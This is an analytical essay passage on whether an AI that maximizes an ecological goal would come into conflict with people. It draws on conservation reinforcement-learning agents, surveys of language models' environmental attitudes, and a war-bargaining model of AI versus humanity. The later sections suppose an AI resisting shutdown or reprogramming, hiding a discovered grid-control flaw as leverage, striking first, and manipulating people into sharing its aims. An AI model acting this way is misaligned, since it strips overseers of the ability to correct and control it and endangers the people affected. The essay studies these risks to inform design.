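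Farmland in the 20th century is an example of the relative kind. *Biodiversity can benefit from climate stabilization despite adverse side effects* gives figures for people and land.

| | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 1.65 billion | 6.15 billion |
| Farmland | 21 million km² | 50 million km² |
| Farmland per person | 1.27 hectares | 0.81 hectares |

Each person needed about a third less land at the end of the century than at the start, but total land use more than doubled because the population almost quadrupled. In terms of the IPAT formula, population growth outweighed improvements in technology.

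Optimists about technology argue that this will not continue. People want food, warmth and comfort, and do not much care how much land it takes to provide them. A person can eat only so much, and the population will probably peak this century, so demand for food has a ceiling. Yields in many poor countries are still far below those elsewhere. Most farmland supports livestock, so a cheap and convincing meat substitute could free a huge area without anyone going hungry.

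There is some evidence that this has begun. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the world's total farmland has shrunk slightly since about 2000, even though food production has kept growing. Most of the reduction is in pasture, while cropland has expanded. Britain and several other rich countries have also cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew, even counting emissions from making the goods they import.

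Sceptics reply that few other wants have a limit. Someone who has eaten enough may still want a bigger house, a second car and more flights. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about seven times as large after a century, so each unit of output would have to do 86 per cent less damage just to keep total damage the same, and that figure would have to keep rising for as long as the economy grew. Farmers may also clear more land if higher yields make farming more profitable.

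The record since 1970 mostly supports the sceptics. Global economic activity has grown by more than 300 per cent, according to UN Bonn's *The Evidence is Clear*, and yearly extraction of materials such as sand, metals, fuels and crops has more than tripled. This is at best relative decoupling, in which material use grows more slowly than the economy but still grows.

People have also become better off while nature declined, a kind of decoupling that does not help nature. The supply of food and timber increased massively in the past century, according to a modelling study summarized by the Environmental Change Institute at Oxford. If people can live well in a damaged world, they have less reason to repair it.

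The sceptics have the stronger case on materials, but on farmland, which matters most for life on land, demand outgrows productivity by quite a small margin. In the reference scenario by Leclère and colleagues, demand grows by at least 70 per cent over the century and the productivity of land by about 60 per cent. Farmland therefore has to grow by roughly 6 per cent (1.7 / 1.6 ≈ 1.06), or somewhat more if demand grows faster. Halving food waste and meat consumption could more than close that gap. But higher yields often come from more fertilizer and pesticide, and land that farmers no longer need becomes habitat only if nobody finds another use for it.

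An environmental optimizer might help with much of this, for example by developing better crops and substitutes for meat, if it expected that to work better than forcing people to change.

### Halting, restoring and maximizing

Whether premise 5 holds depends on the optimizer's goal. The easiest goal is to halt the decline, which is a threshold goal. The scenarios suggest that people can halt the decline caused by land use by about 2050 without going hungry, though climate change and invasive species could still keep the overall decline going. An earlier deadline could change the answer, because a plan that works by 2050 would fail a 2030 deadline, and more drastic plans would then look better to the optimizer.

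Restoring a past state is harder, and how much harder depends on the date and the measure. Land-use change reduced biodiversity by between 2 and 11 per cent during the 20th century, according to iDiv's *Climate change could become the main driver of biodiversity decline by mid-century*. The best scenarios gain a few per cent by 2050, so undoing the last century's losses from land use may be possible on some measures, though the comparison is rough because the studies use different indicators. Returning the Living Planet Index to its 1970 level would be much harder. The index stands at 0.27 of that level, so the average monitored population would have to grow almost fourfold. No arrangement, with or without people, can bring back all extinct species.

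An optimizer that maximizes its score will always have more to gain from land that people use, at least if the measure treats an undisturbed site as perfect. It would therefore not stop after returning half the land to nature. Leclère (2018) cites an estimate that returning even half of each land ecoregion to nature would reduce the world's crop calories by 3 to 29 per cent. People could make up for a 3 per cent loss by wasting less food, but a 29 per cent loss would cause severe shortages unless they also fed fewer crops to animals.

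Suppose everyone ate only plants, and farms and towns took up 10 per cent of habitable land, with a mean species abundance of 0.2. If all other land recovered fully and scored 1, the average would be 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92, compared with about 0.56 for the world's land in 2015. This rough calculation suggests that the optimizer could achieve most of its goal with people present. People would have to give up livestock, most logging and almost every other use of wild land, and many would not accept what remained as enough. The optimizer would also have a reason to go further, because it could still gain the last 0.08 by taking the fields that feed everyone.

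## How existing AI systems treat people when the goal is ecological

No environmental optimizer exists yet, but some narrower AI systems already look for the actions that score best on an ecological measure, and their designs show how they treat people. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no single ecological goal, but researchers have tested how much they appear to value nature.

### How CAPTAIN chooses land to protect

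CAPTAIN is a program that recommends which areas to protect when money is limited. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, trained it by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behavior to increase that reward. The agent trains in a simulation because nobody could test thousands of park systems in a real country.

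The simulated country is a grid of cells that can contain thousands of species. Individuals die, others replace them, and some spread to nearby cells. The climate changes, and human disturbance, such as logging or trawling, increases over time. Disturbance raises the death rate of sensitive species and lowers the number of individuals a cell can support. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent monitors the country. At a minimum it learns which species live in each area, and in some versions also how many individuals there are.
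2. A small neural network rates each area, using information such as how many of its species have no protection elsewhere, how many are rare, and how much of the remaining budget the area would cost.
3. The agent protects an area if it can afford to. Human disturbance there immediately drops to a very low level and stays low, though the climate keeps changing.
4. At the end of the simulation, the agent's reward depends on which species have survived. The training program makes random changes to the network, runs more simulations, and keeps moving towards the versions that earn more.

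When the agent monitored the country at every step, its choices protected 26 per cent more species on average than random choices did. When the designers instead rewarded an agent for the amount of land protected, it bought the cheapest land, and 13.6 per cent more species died out than under random choices.

Silvestro and colleagues also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used conservation planning software. CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64 per cent of simulations when both programs chose all the areas at once, and in 77.2 per cent when they chose one area at a time. In a test with data on 1,517 tree species in Madagascar, the goal was to protect at least a tenth of every species' range without protecting more than a tenth of the country. CAPTAIN succeeded in 68 per cent of its runs and Marxan in 2 per cent at most.

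The Madagascar result understates how well Marxan performed. Its plans protected 14 per cent of the typical species' range, but a run counted as a failure if even one of the 1,517 species fell short. Marxan is also usually used to find the cheapest way to meet a target rather than the best use of a fixed budget. CAPTAIN's own developers ran the comparison.

### People as disturbance and as cost

A later version of CAPTAIN chooses land to restore. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, give the formula by which it updates the population of each species in each cell:

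number next step = number now × (1 − sensitivity × disturbance) × growth + arrivals

The result cannot exceed the number the cell would hold in its natural state. Disturbance runs from 0 to 1. In a test on South America's Atlantic Forest, the team gave natural forest a score of 0, farmed land 0.7 and towns 1. On farmed land with no new arrivals, a tree species with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a growth factor of 1.2 shrinks by 22 per cent at each step, because its number is multiplied by (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) × 1.2 = 0.78. If the agent restores the cell, disturbance falls to 0 and the species grows by 20 per cent instead.

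Disturbance can't be negative, so this formula, like GLOBIO, has no way to represent people who help wildlife. At best, people have no effect.

People also enter the calculation as a cost. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum:

reward = *a* × carbon gained + *b* × biodiversity gained + *c* × money saved

In the Atlantic Forest, the cost of restoring a cell depended on its elevation, the travel time to the nearest town, and the value of the crops grown there. Farmers' losses therefore count only through the value of their crops. If two farms had the same elevation and travel time to town, restoring the one with the less valuable crops would cost the agent less, even if the family there had no other income.

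In the simulations, Silvestro and colleagues also barred the agent from the most expensive 5 per cent of cells. These represented inhabited areas that restoration would displace, or places with things that cannot be moved. The agent had to restore a fixed number of cells, about 30 per cent of the land.

The biodiversity part of the reward is highest when every individual of every species lives in a restored cell. Without the limits set by the cost, the exclusions and the fixed number of cells, the agent would therefore earn the highest possible reward by restoring the whole map, including towns. This follows from the developers' formula, in which human activity can only do harm, so it is not independent evidence for premise 3, about the benefits of changing human activity.

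In the Atlantic Forest, the agent chose cells across most of the price range outside urban areas, including expensive land, even though saving money carried half of the total weight.

The agent also protected far fewer species when its reward left out biodiversity. With a weight of zero on biodiversity and 0.5 on carbon, the risk of extinction fell for 30 per cent of the simulated species. With weights of 0.1 and 0.4, it fell for more than 70 per cent, and the carbon gain was only slightly smaller. Many plans evidently stored almost as much carbon, and a small weight on biodiversity was enough to make the agent pick one that was much better for wildlife.

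A small weight on people's welfare might help people in the same way if many plans were almost equally good for nature. But in the lake model, a small weight on the catch did not save any fishing, because every fish caught lowered the ecological score. CAPTAIN's reward has no term for welfare, so these experiments can't show which case is more typical.

Silvestro and colleagues, four of whom co-founded the company Captain Technologies, write that planners should build in the needs and knowledge of Indigenous and local communities. One way is to offer the agent only land that is really available for restoration. They say work on this has begun.

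### A fishing quota with people's catch as the goal

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to set fishing quotas, but with a different kind of goal. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) studies walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch under special licences in about 30 lakes in Alberta, Canada. Walleye numbers are hard to manage because the fish occasionally produce far more young than usual. In the paper's simulation, this happened about once in 40 years and resulted in 10 to 30 times the normal number of young.

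Each simulated year, the agent received an imprecise estimate of the total weight of fish in the lake, and in some versions the average weight of a fish. Its only action was to set the share of catchable fish that people would take. Its reward was the total catch over 1,000 years.

Fishing therefore puts pressure on the fish, but it is also the purpose of the system. An agent that permanently banned fishing would score zero, so conserving fish raises an agent's score only because people can catch them later.

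The team tried three versions of the reward:

- **Total catch.** The agent did about as well as the best simple rule.
- **Steady catch.** This reward gave less credit for very large catches. Again the agent did no better than a simple rule, which was to take about 13 per cent of the fish every year.
- **Large fish only.** The agent did about 30 per cent better than the simple rules when it knew the average weight of the fish. It stopped fishing after a big crop of young, waited for them to grow, and then took up to about three-quarters of the catchable fish in a year.

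The last rule would suit anglers who can wait years for a large fish, but not people who need food or income every year. So a reward based only on human benefits can still leave out the people who depend on those benefits most.

Such a system may also restrict fishing more than human managers do. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained an agent to maximize the long-term catch in a simple simulated fishery, then gave it estimates of the stock of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The agent set quotas well below the actual catch in every year, and as the stock kept falling, it would have closed the fishery until the fish recovered. Nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered under those quotas, but the result shows that an AI can recommend a temporary fishing ban even when its goal is to maximize the long-term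 catch.

### What the list of actions rules out

A reinforcement learning agent can choose only from the actions its designers have listed. CAPTAIN can select areas, and the walleye agent can set a percentage. Neither can threaten a farmer, mislead a minister or hire guards, even if doing so would raise its score. Such a limit, like the rights Regan proposed, protects people more reliably than a penalty in the score does.

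Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy*, argue that whoever defines the actions, the reward and the simulated world has a great deal of power over the resulting policy. One of their examples is an experimental agent meant to keep a simple model of the planet within environmental limits. It can tax carbon, subsidize renewable energy or protect nature. Its list of possible actions does not include reducing the number of people, so it cannot choose to do that. A company that wrote the list could also leave out a tax that would hurt its profits.

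Chapman and colleagues report that most uses of reinforcement learning in environmental policy were still proposals in 2022. COTSbot, a robot submarine for Australia's Great Barrier Reef, did act directly on living things. It recognizes crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and kills them by injection. Its designers targeted the starfish, although people also damage the reef.

Some proposed systems do act against people. Chapman and colleagues list one that plans ranger patrols using live information about poachers. It models poachers as opponents and has to predict their movements. But poaching is already illegal, and human rangers decide how to treat anyone they find.

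Limiting an AI to a few actions protects people less when those actions are vague. CAPTAIN "protects" or "restores" a cell in a single step, and the disturbance there disappears. In reality, officials might pay farmers to change their methods, buy the land, or evict the people who live on it. In the restoration version, the cost can include displacing the cause of the disturbance, which could be a settlement. Although CAPTAIN can't evict anyone itself, it can produce a map that people could follow only by evicting others.

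### Whether language models are greener than people

CAPTAIN's developers chose its goal. A language model's environmental attitudes come less directly from its training, so researchers have tried to measure them with questions written for people.

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a survey of environmental awareness in Germany, which 2,552 adults had answered in 2024. Seven questions measured emotional concern, for example whether it is worrying to think about the environment that future generations will inherit. Ten measured beliefs, such as whether everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. The team converted the answers into two scores from 0 to 10.

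Nineteen of the models scored higher than the average German on both scales, and four scored lower on both. The differences were mostly moderate, since 22 models fell within the range that covers about two-thirds of the German population. The scores showed no clear link to a model's size or country of origin.

The models gave less green answers when the question was about money. Most put the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at 50 to 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency estimates the damage at 300 euros. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into such figures, because a model's answer about how much to spend on ecosystems could change enormously depending on whether the question used billions or trillions.

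The survey answers also changed with the role the researchers gave a model, such as finance director or environmental campaigner, and with the role they claimed for themselves. The table shows how far, on average, three models moved from their usual positions on a plot of the two scores.

| Model | Researchers assigned the model a role | Researchers claimed a role for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
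| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

Models gave greener answers in the role of an environmental campaigner and less green ones in the role of an economic liberal. These shifts are large, given that nearly all the models' usual scores lay between 6 and 10, so it is doubtful that a model brings one fixed view of nature to every task.

A second study, Jaung's *Does AI value the environment?*, compared what models and people would pay to protect nature. The journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change* has accepted the paper, and Jaung summarizes it in *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?* Jaung used choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in environmental quality and price. One option might protect more forest for 20 euros a year in extra tax, and another might change nothing and cost nothing. Researchers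 use many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. If an extra 1 per cent of forest adds 0.04 to an option's appeal and each extra euro takes away 0.02, the chooser is willing to pay 2 euros for each extra per cent.

Jaung collected choice experiments with people from 21 countries and gave the same choices to three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models' choices placed a higher value on nature than people's did, especially in Western countries, and particularly on nature for its own sake and for future generations. A model can choose the greener option without bearing the consequences, such as a tax or a job lost when a fishery closes. Jaung warns that policies based on such values could hurt small-scale fishers, farmers and people who depend on forests.

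This finding is consistent with the low carbon prices in the German study. Jaung compared the models with what ordinary people would pay, while Kunkel and colleagues compared them with an expert estimate of damage. A model can value nature more than the public does and still put the cost of pollution below the expert estimate.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, models from around 2024 were asked how to end the exploitation of nature, even if that meant radical changes to civilization. Open models varied more in their behavior than commercial ones, whose safeguards probably limited what they said.

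### Attitudes and actions

Survey answers show the attitudes a model expresses when asked, not what it would do with an ecological goal and the power to pursue it. A model that agrees people should accept a lower standard of living might favour persuading, paying or forcing them, and the German survey did not include a question about which. The researchers also required short answers without explanations, so the models could not add that they would reject force.

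Moderate answers also don't prove that a model is safe. A model with average views about nature might still carry out a harmful plan if its user gave it an ecological target and told it to ignore everything else. To test this, researchers would have to give models such a target in a realistic simulation, offer some actions that harm people and some that don't, and see which the models chose. Neither the German survey nor Jaung's choice experiments did this.

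The question is becoming more practical as language models start to take actions as well as answer questions. Kunkel and colleagues mention AI agents that make purchases or support political decisions, and expect models' environmental effects to grow as the models gain more freedom to decide. CAPTAIN has an ecological goal but can only choose areas on a map. A language model with the same goal and access to email and a bank account could write to officials, hire contractors or buy land, and nobody could list all of its possible actions in advance.

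## Whether the conflict is structural or incidental

An environmental optimizer and people might come into conflict because of a mistake, because of lasting facts about the world, such as the limited supply of land, or purely because of their aims. Engineers can correct a mistake, but they cannot create more land, and no new technology would end a conflict that came from the aims alone.

### Three tests

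Each kind of conflict goes away under a different change, so the changes can serve as tests.

1. Change the plan. Keep the facts and both sides' aims as they are, but let both sides plan without mistakes. If some outcome within reach would then satisfy both, the conflict is incidental.
2. Change the facts. If no plan satisfies both sides, imagine a world that differs in some lasting way, such as one where growing food takes no land. If both sides could be satisfied there, the conflict is structural.
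3. Change the aims. If no possible world would satisfy both sides, the conflict is necessary. It ends only if one of them comes to want something else.

Suppose an AI looks after a lake and has to keep at least 800 fish in it. If it bans all fishing because a faulty sensor shows only 100, the conflict is incidental, and repairing the sensor ends it. If its goal is to have as many fish as possible, no repair will help, because every fish people catch lowers the stock. That conflict is structural rather than necessary, because it would end if people could get equally good fish from tanks. A conflict would be necessary if the AI's goal were that nobody should ever fish and people wanted to fish for its own sake.

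Real cases are harder to classify, partly because it is hard to tell which facts will last. Plants will always need light and space, but governments that have repeatedly missed their targets for protecting nature could start meeting them. Someone who sees these failures as a mistake will call the resulting conflict incidental, while someone who expects them to continue will call it structural.

The conflict with Russell's climate control system is incidental while its designers can still edit its goal, and becomes structural once they cannot. If they forgot to mention people in the goal, they made an error that they would want to correct. The system itself made no error, because getting rid of people does serve its goal, and a new goal would be a change of aims for it rather than a better plan.

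Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) use "structural" in another sense in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They argue that language models learn the full range of human interactions from human writing, including threats and blackmail, and may reproduce coercion when one side has far more power or faces a threat. This could happen with any goal, so it does not show whether an ecological goal in particular sets a system against people. Such learned behavior might affect how an optimizer built on a language model would act once a conflict had begun.

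### Four imaginary worlds

If people lived comfortably in space stations that took nothing from the Earth, and wanted nothing more, the optimizer could restore the whole planet and both sides would be satisfied without changing their aims. The conflict is therefore not necessary, at least when the ecological measure scores only the condition of other living things. If the measure counted people's presence on Earth as damage in itself, and people wanted to go on living there, no change in circumstances could satisfy both sides.

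Even if people needed no land, many would still want things that use it, such as a house by the sea or beef from a real cow, so the optimizer would still have a reason to oppose them. The conflict would be smaller, because people defend luxuries less fiercely than food.

In a second hypothetical world, machines do all the polluting. If they work for people, the conflict with people largely remains, because the nature-protecting AI can reduce the damage by reducing what people ask for. If the machines instead belong to another AI that runs its own mines and factories and sells nothing to anyone, the nature-protecting AI would have a reason to act against that AI but not against people, who might even be useful allies.

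In the third hypothetical world, everyone agrees with the AI's goal. If they cared about nothing except the condition of nature, they would give up their farms, and perhaps their lives, without resistance, so premise 4, that people will resist the change, would be false. But real people who love nature also love their children, so they could share much of the goal and still disagree about how much to give up. They might also disagree about who should give it up. For example, a village may favour rewilding but want it done in the next valley.

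An optimizer might also try to end the conflict by persuading or manipulating people into adopting its aims. People have good reason to fear this, even though it would involve no fight.

In the last world, which is close to reality, the AI itself harms nature. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists the materials that go into AI hardware, the water and electricity that data centres use, and the electronic waste they leave behind. A consistent optimizer would count all of this harm. If its equipment does 4 points of damage a year and its work prevents 10, it should keep running. Once it has finished the main repairs and prevents only 3 points a year, its goal gives it a reason to switch itself off.

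### The bargaining model of war

A structural conflict need not lead to a fight. Countries often want the same territory but usually do not go to war over it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they ever do. Because war harms both sides, they would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in.

His model has two sides dividing something worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Applied to an AI and humanity in dispute over land, the value of fighting is

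for the AI: *p* − *c*

for people: (1 − *p*) − *k*

where *p* is the probability that the AI wins, *c* is its cost of fighting, and *k* is people's cost. Both costs are shares of the land's value.

Suppose the AI would win a fight over the land with probability 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the land by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.2 to people. Both sides do better than fighting under any agreement that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 of the land and people the remaining 0.2 to 0.4. The range is as wide as the two losses combined, because an agreement avoids both.

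This result is a serious problem for premise 5, that no available arrangement gives both sides enough. If "enough" means more than a side could expect from fighting, Fearon's model implies that such an arrangement nearly always exists. The two sides' aims still conflict, though, because the AI would rather have every hectare that people keep.

Fearon's argument requires three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that one side would win, and both sides know that there is. Second, neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average value. Third, the two sides can divide whatever is in dispute.

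Whether the second assumption holds for an environmental optimizer depends on the ecological measure it uses. An optimizer that values every hectare equally is neutral about gambling, as in the example. One that counts surviving species is more cautious, because the first hectares add the most species. A common rule of thumb in ecology is that the number of species rises roughly with the fourth root of the area, so 13 per cent of the land would support about 60 per cent of the species. This optimizer would accept 13 per cent rather than fight, and the range would run from 0.13 to 0.8.

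A threshold goal can be better or worse for people, depending on where the threshold is. Suppose the optimizer needs at least 90 per cent of the land and gets no credit for less. People would rather fight than keep only 10 per cent, so no deal is possible. If it needs only 50 per cent, it will accept a deal that leaves people the other half, which is more than they could keep under any deal with the original optimizer.

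War would also damage the nature the optimizer is trying to protect. If that damage raised its wartime losses from 0.1 to 0.3, it would accept as little as 0.4 of the land.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Fearon concludes that rational opponents fail to reach a deal mainly because they hide information or cannot trust each other's promises. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He argues that both problems would be worse between AI and people than they usually are between states.

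Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning and people think they have a 50 per cent chance. If fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10 per cent of the land, the AI will insist on at least 80 per cent of the land and people on at least 40 per cent. Those shares add up to 120 per cent, so no division can satisfy both.

Sometimes a side cannot show the other how strong it is without becoming weaker, so the obvious remedy is not always available. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had better intelligence and a better plan of attack, but explaining the plan would have helped Russia defend against it. An AI that had found a flaw in the electricity grid's controls would be in a similar position, because people would repair the flaw as soon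 as they heard of it.

Goldstein adds that AI abilities are hard to measure, that nobody has fought a war against AI, and that humans may be overconfident. Some people may assume that AI systems will always be docile, which amounts to putting humanity's chance of victory at 100 per cent. Tough bargaining by the AI might not correct this overconfidence. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of winning a war because their opponent refused to back down.

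Two sides can go to war even if both know everything, if promises between them can't be trusted. Suppose they divide the land once in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles both divisions. People have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period, but the AI will have a 70 per cent chance in the second. The loss from fighting is 0.1.

- If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
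- If they wait, the most the AI can offer them now is all of the land, worth 1. In the second period it will be strong enough to leave them with only 0.2, for a total of 1.2.

People therefore attack. Both sides would have done better if people had kept 0.7 of the land in each period, but the AI would have had no reason to keep a promise to allow this once it was stronger. Fearon points out that the weakening side has enough reason to attack if it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack.

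Goldstein thinks this is a particular danger with AI, because its abilities can grow quickly and in sudden jumps. In the example, if the AI's chance of winning rose to only 50 per cent, waiting would be worth up to 1.4 to people, and a deal would be possible. This is one reason he recommends limiting how fast AI improves.

An environmental optimizer would have its own reason to distrust a promise to stop clearing forest by some future date, because governments have so often missed their biodiversity targets. It might demand control instead.

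But some concessions change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more. Letting an optimizer run the electricity grid could be a sensible part of a climate agreement, but the optimizer would then be much harder to resist. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining over an off switch, because whichever side wins that negotiation is stronger in the next one.

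A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a stable deal. Suppose the AI wins with probability 0.85 if it attacks first, but only 0.55 if people do. If the AI will attack unless it gets at least 0.75 of the land, and people will attack unless its share is below 0.65, no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself, and thinks it mostly makes other causes worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

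*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law creates a similar trap. The owner of an AI with unwanted goals can legally switch it off or reprogram it, so the AI has a reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defeating the other even though both would prefer peace.

The stakes in some disputes are also hard to divide. People can dam a river or leave it open to migrating fish, with no useful compromise in between. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could cause a war in theory, but thinks opponents can usually compensate each other with something else. Money would matter to an environmental optimizer only if it could spend it on nature, but people could offer to remove a dam from another river. That offer would fail if the fish lived only in the first river and the optimizer counted losing the species as a loss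 that nothing else could offset.

Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really another problem of trust. In the dam case, the sides could draw lots, with a 70 per cent chance of the AI winning. This would give each side the same odds as a war, without the damage of fighting. They don't do this because the loser might fight anyway.

The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add the losses from keeping the peace to the list. In the original example, the AI needs 0.6 and people need 0.2, which leaves 0.2 to spare. If these losses exceeded 0.2, for example because species kept dying out while the two sides negotiated, too little would be left to satisfy both.

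### Trade, and an AI that is much stronger

Salib and Goldstein propose to escape the prisoner's dilemma by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They expect peace to come from a very large number of small trades, each leaving both sides a little better off, because war would forfeit the gains from all future trades. They doubt that a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would work, since nobody would be left to enforce it.

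Trade with people could work against an environmental optimizer's goal. If it gave farmers a better crop variety in return for turning some fields into wetland, both sides would gain. If it gave them cheap energy instead, they might use it to build roads through the remaining forest. Trade makes people richer, and the optimizer would have to subtract the damage they did with that wealth from what it gained by trading. The growing wealth that is supposed to keep most AI systems peaceful could therefore give this one a reason to stop trading.

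In another respect, an environmental optimizer would be easier to deal with, because it already cares about places. Goldstein worries that AI and people would have trouble limiting a war, because AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory comparable to ours. He suggests giving them a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides can recognize a border. With an environmental optimizer, coastlines, rivers and the edges of national parks could serve as borders, although it would still want the land on the other side.

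All of this becomes less reassuring as the AI grows stronger. The table assumes that fighting costs people 0.1.

| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Share people could keep in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 |

A deal is still possible in the last row, but it gives people at most 2 per cent of the land. If the dispute were over all the world's habitable land, that share would be less than a third of the area now used to grow the crops people eat directly. Goldstein does not apply the model to cases this unequal, and compares them to people stepping on anthills.

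Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful even to an AI that was better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. For example, the AI might be able to do 100 units of research or 20 units of ranger work in an hour, while a person can do one unit of either. For each unit of ranger work, the AI gives up 5 units of research but a person gives up only 1, so the AI gains by hiring people as rangers and doing the research itself.

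Comparative advantage protects people less well from an environmental optimizer, because it shows that their work can be worth something but not that it is worth more than the damage done by supporting them. A ranger, for example, has to eat, and growing the food takes land. If the ranger's work adds 2 points to the condition of nature and their food, house and travel take away 3, the optimizer gets a better result without the ranger.

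### The case that the conflict is structural

The best case for a structural conflict accepts all five premises and adds that land is limited and people cannot eat without using some of it. An AI that maximizes a measure scoring farmed land below wild land would try to take even people's last fields, which they cannot give up. The conflict would not come from a misunderstanding on either side, so no better plan would satisfy both.

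Someone who takes this view can accept Fearon's result and still defend premise 5. A deal that both sides prefer to war is not available if neither can trust the other to keep it, and trust is hardest when one side is quickly growing stronger. Even a deal that held would only be a truce, because the AI would have a reason to ask for more whenever its power grew.

The argument is strong for a powerful system that maximizes its objective and much weaker for other systems. It depends on premise 1, that the system ranks outcomes by the condition of nature alone, and nobody has to build such a system. If the goal were a threshold that the world could reach with people well fed, the system would have no reason to take their last fields.

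### The case that it is incidental

The argument that the conflict is incidental starts from what the designers want. Hardly anyone who cares about nature wants it in perfect condition with nobody left to see it. Designers who left people out of the objective would have made a mistake, and should correct it before giving the system any power. On this view, premise 1 doesn't describe anything sensible people would build on purpose.

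It also disputes premises 4 and 5. Much of the damage comes from waste that people would be glad to avoid, and modelled scenarios suggest that the world could reverse the losses from land use without anyone going hungry. An AI that helped people do this would be helping them do something they already want.

Calling the conflict incidental is convincing as advice to designers, but not as a description of what would happen if they failed to follow it. A mistake is easy to correct only if people notice it while they can still change the system, and a capable optimizer would have a reason to stop them from doing either. Even without waste, people would still need fields, houses and power stations, which damage nature, and an optimizer with a maximizing goal would count them as losses.

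### An older conflict between the economy and the biosphere

O'Neill and colleagues work in post-growth economics, which rejects economic growth as a goal for rich countries. They think the main cause of ecological damage is an economy organized around endless growth, and that an AI developed in that economy is likely to serve the same goal. They worry more about an AI that pursues growth and treats people as resources to use up than about one that protects nature too well.

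On this view the conflict exists with or without AI. It would be structural under the second test, because it would end if economies could grow without using more land, energy and materials. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that this will happen, since people tend to use efficiency savings to produce and consume more, and they would rather change the aims of economies.

Instead of optimizing, they propose "satisficing", which means staying within several separate minimum and maximum levels at once without pushing any to the extreme. As a guide they recommend the "Doughnut", a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks what everyone needs, such as food, health and education, its outer ring marks the planetary boundaries, and the goal is to keep humanity between the two. Legal caps on resource use would stop people from using the savings from efficiency for further growth.

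This position rejects premise 1, because a system with the Doughnut as its goal would fail if people went hungry. It also rejects premise 5, because O'Neill and colleagues think there can be enough for everyone within the planet's limits. They would reword premise 2 to blame a particular kind of economy instead of human activity in general.

The rewording is not a complete explanation, because extinctions also followed people's arrival in Australia and Madagascar. It fits the past 50 years much better, when consumption and trade grew faster than population. The Doughnut is a safer goal than maximizing either growth or wilderness. As with the lake threshold, though, an optimizer that maximized the probability of meeting that goal could restrict people far more than is needed to stay within the boundaries.

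Pérez-Ortiz is also more worried about how AI changes the world around it than about an AI turning on people. She argues that a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still make ecological problems worse. Self-driving cars are one of her examples. The technology cuts a car's emissions on the road by an average of 21 per cent, but it makes travel easier, and estimates of the extra driving per household range from 2 to 47 per cent. Self-driving electric cars may cause about 8 per cent more emissions than ordinary electric ones when manufacturing and infrastructure are included.

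She treats people as part of the Earth system, so she would reject premise 5's assumption that there are two separate sides. She also expects AI systems with narrow objectives to destabilize complex systems more often than they help, which would be a reason not to build an environmental optimizer at all.

In her example, however, correcting the narrow objective makes the system better for nature but also brings it into conflict with more of what people do. A system that measured only emissions per kilometre would not count the extra driving and would leave people free to do it. If it measured the whole effect on nature, it would have a reason to stop people from taking trips they wanted to take.

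An environmental optimizer would also change the older conflict by becoming a party to it. At present the same people are usually on both sides. A farmer wants a good harvest and a clean river, and voters want cheap food as well as forests, so much of the bargaining takes place within a family, a town or a parliament. The optimizer would aim only for the clean river and the forests, so people would have to bargain with it for things like the harvest, which they now weigh against nature themselves.
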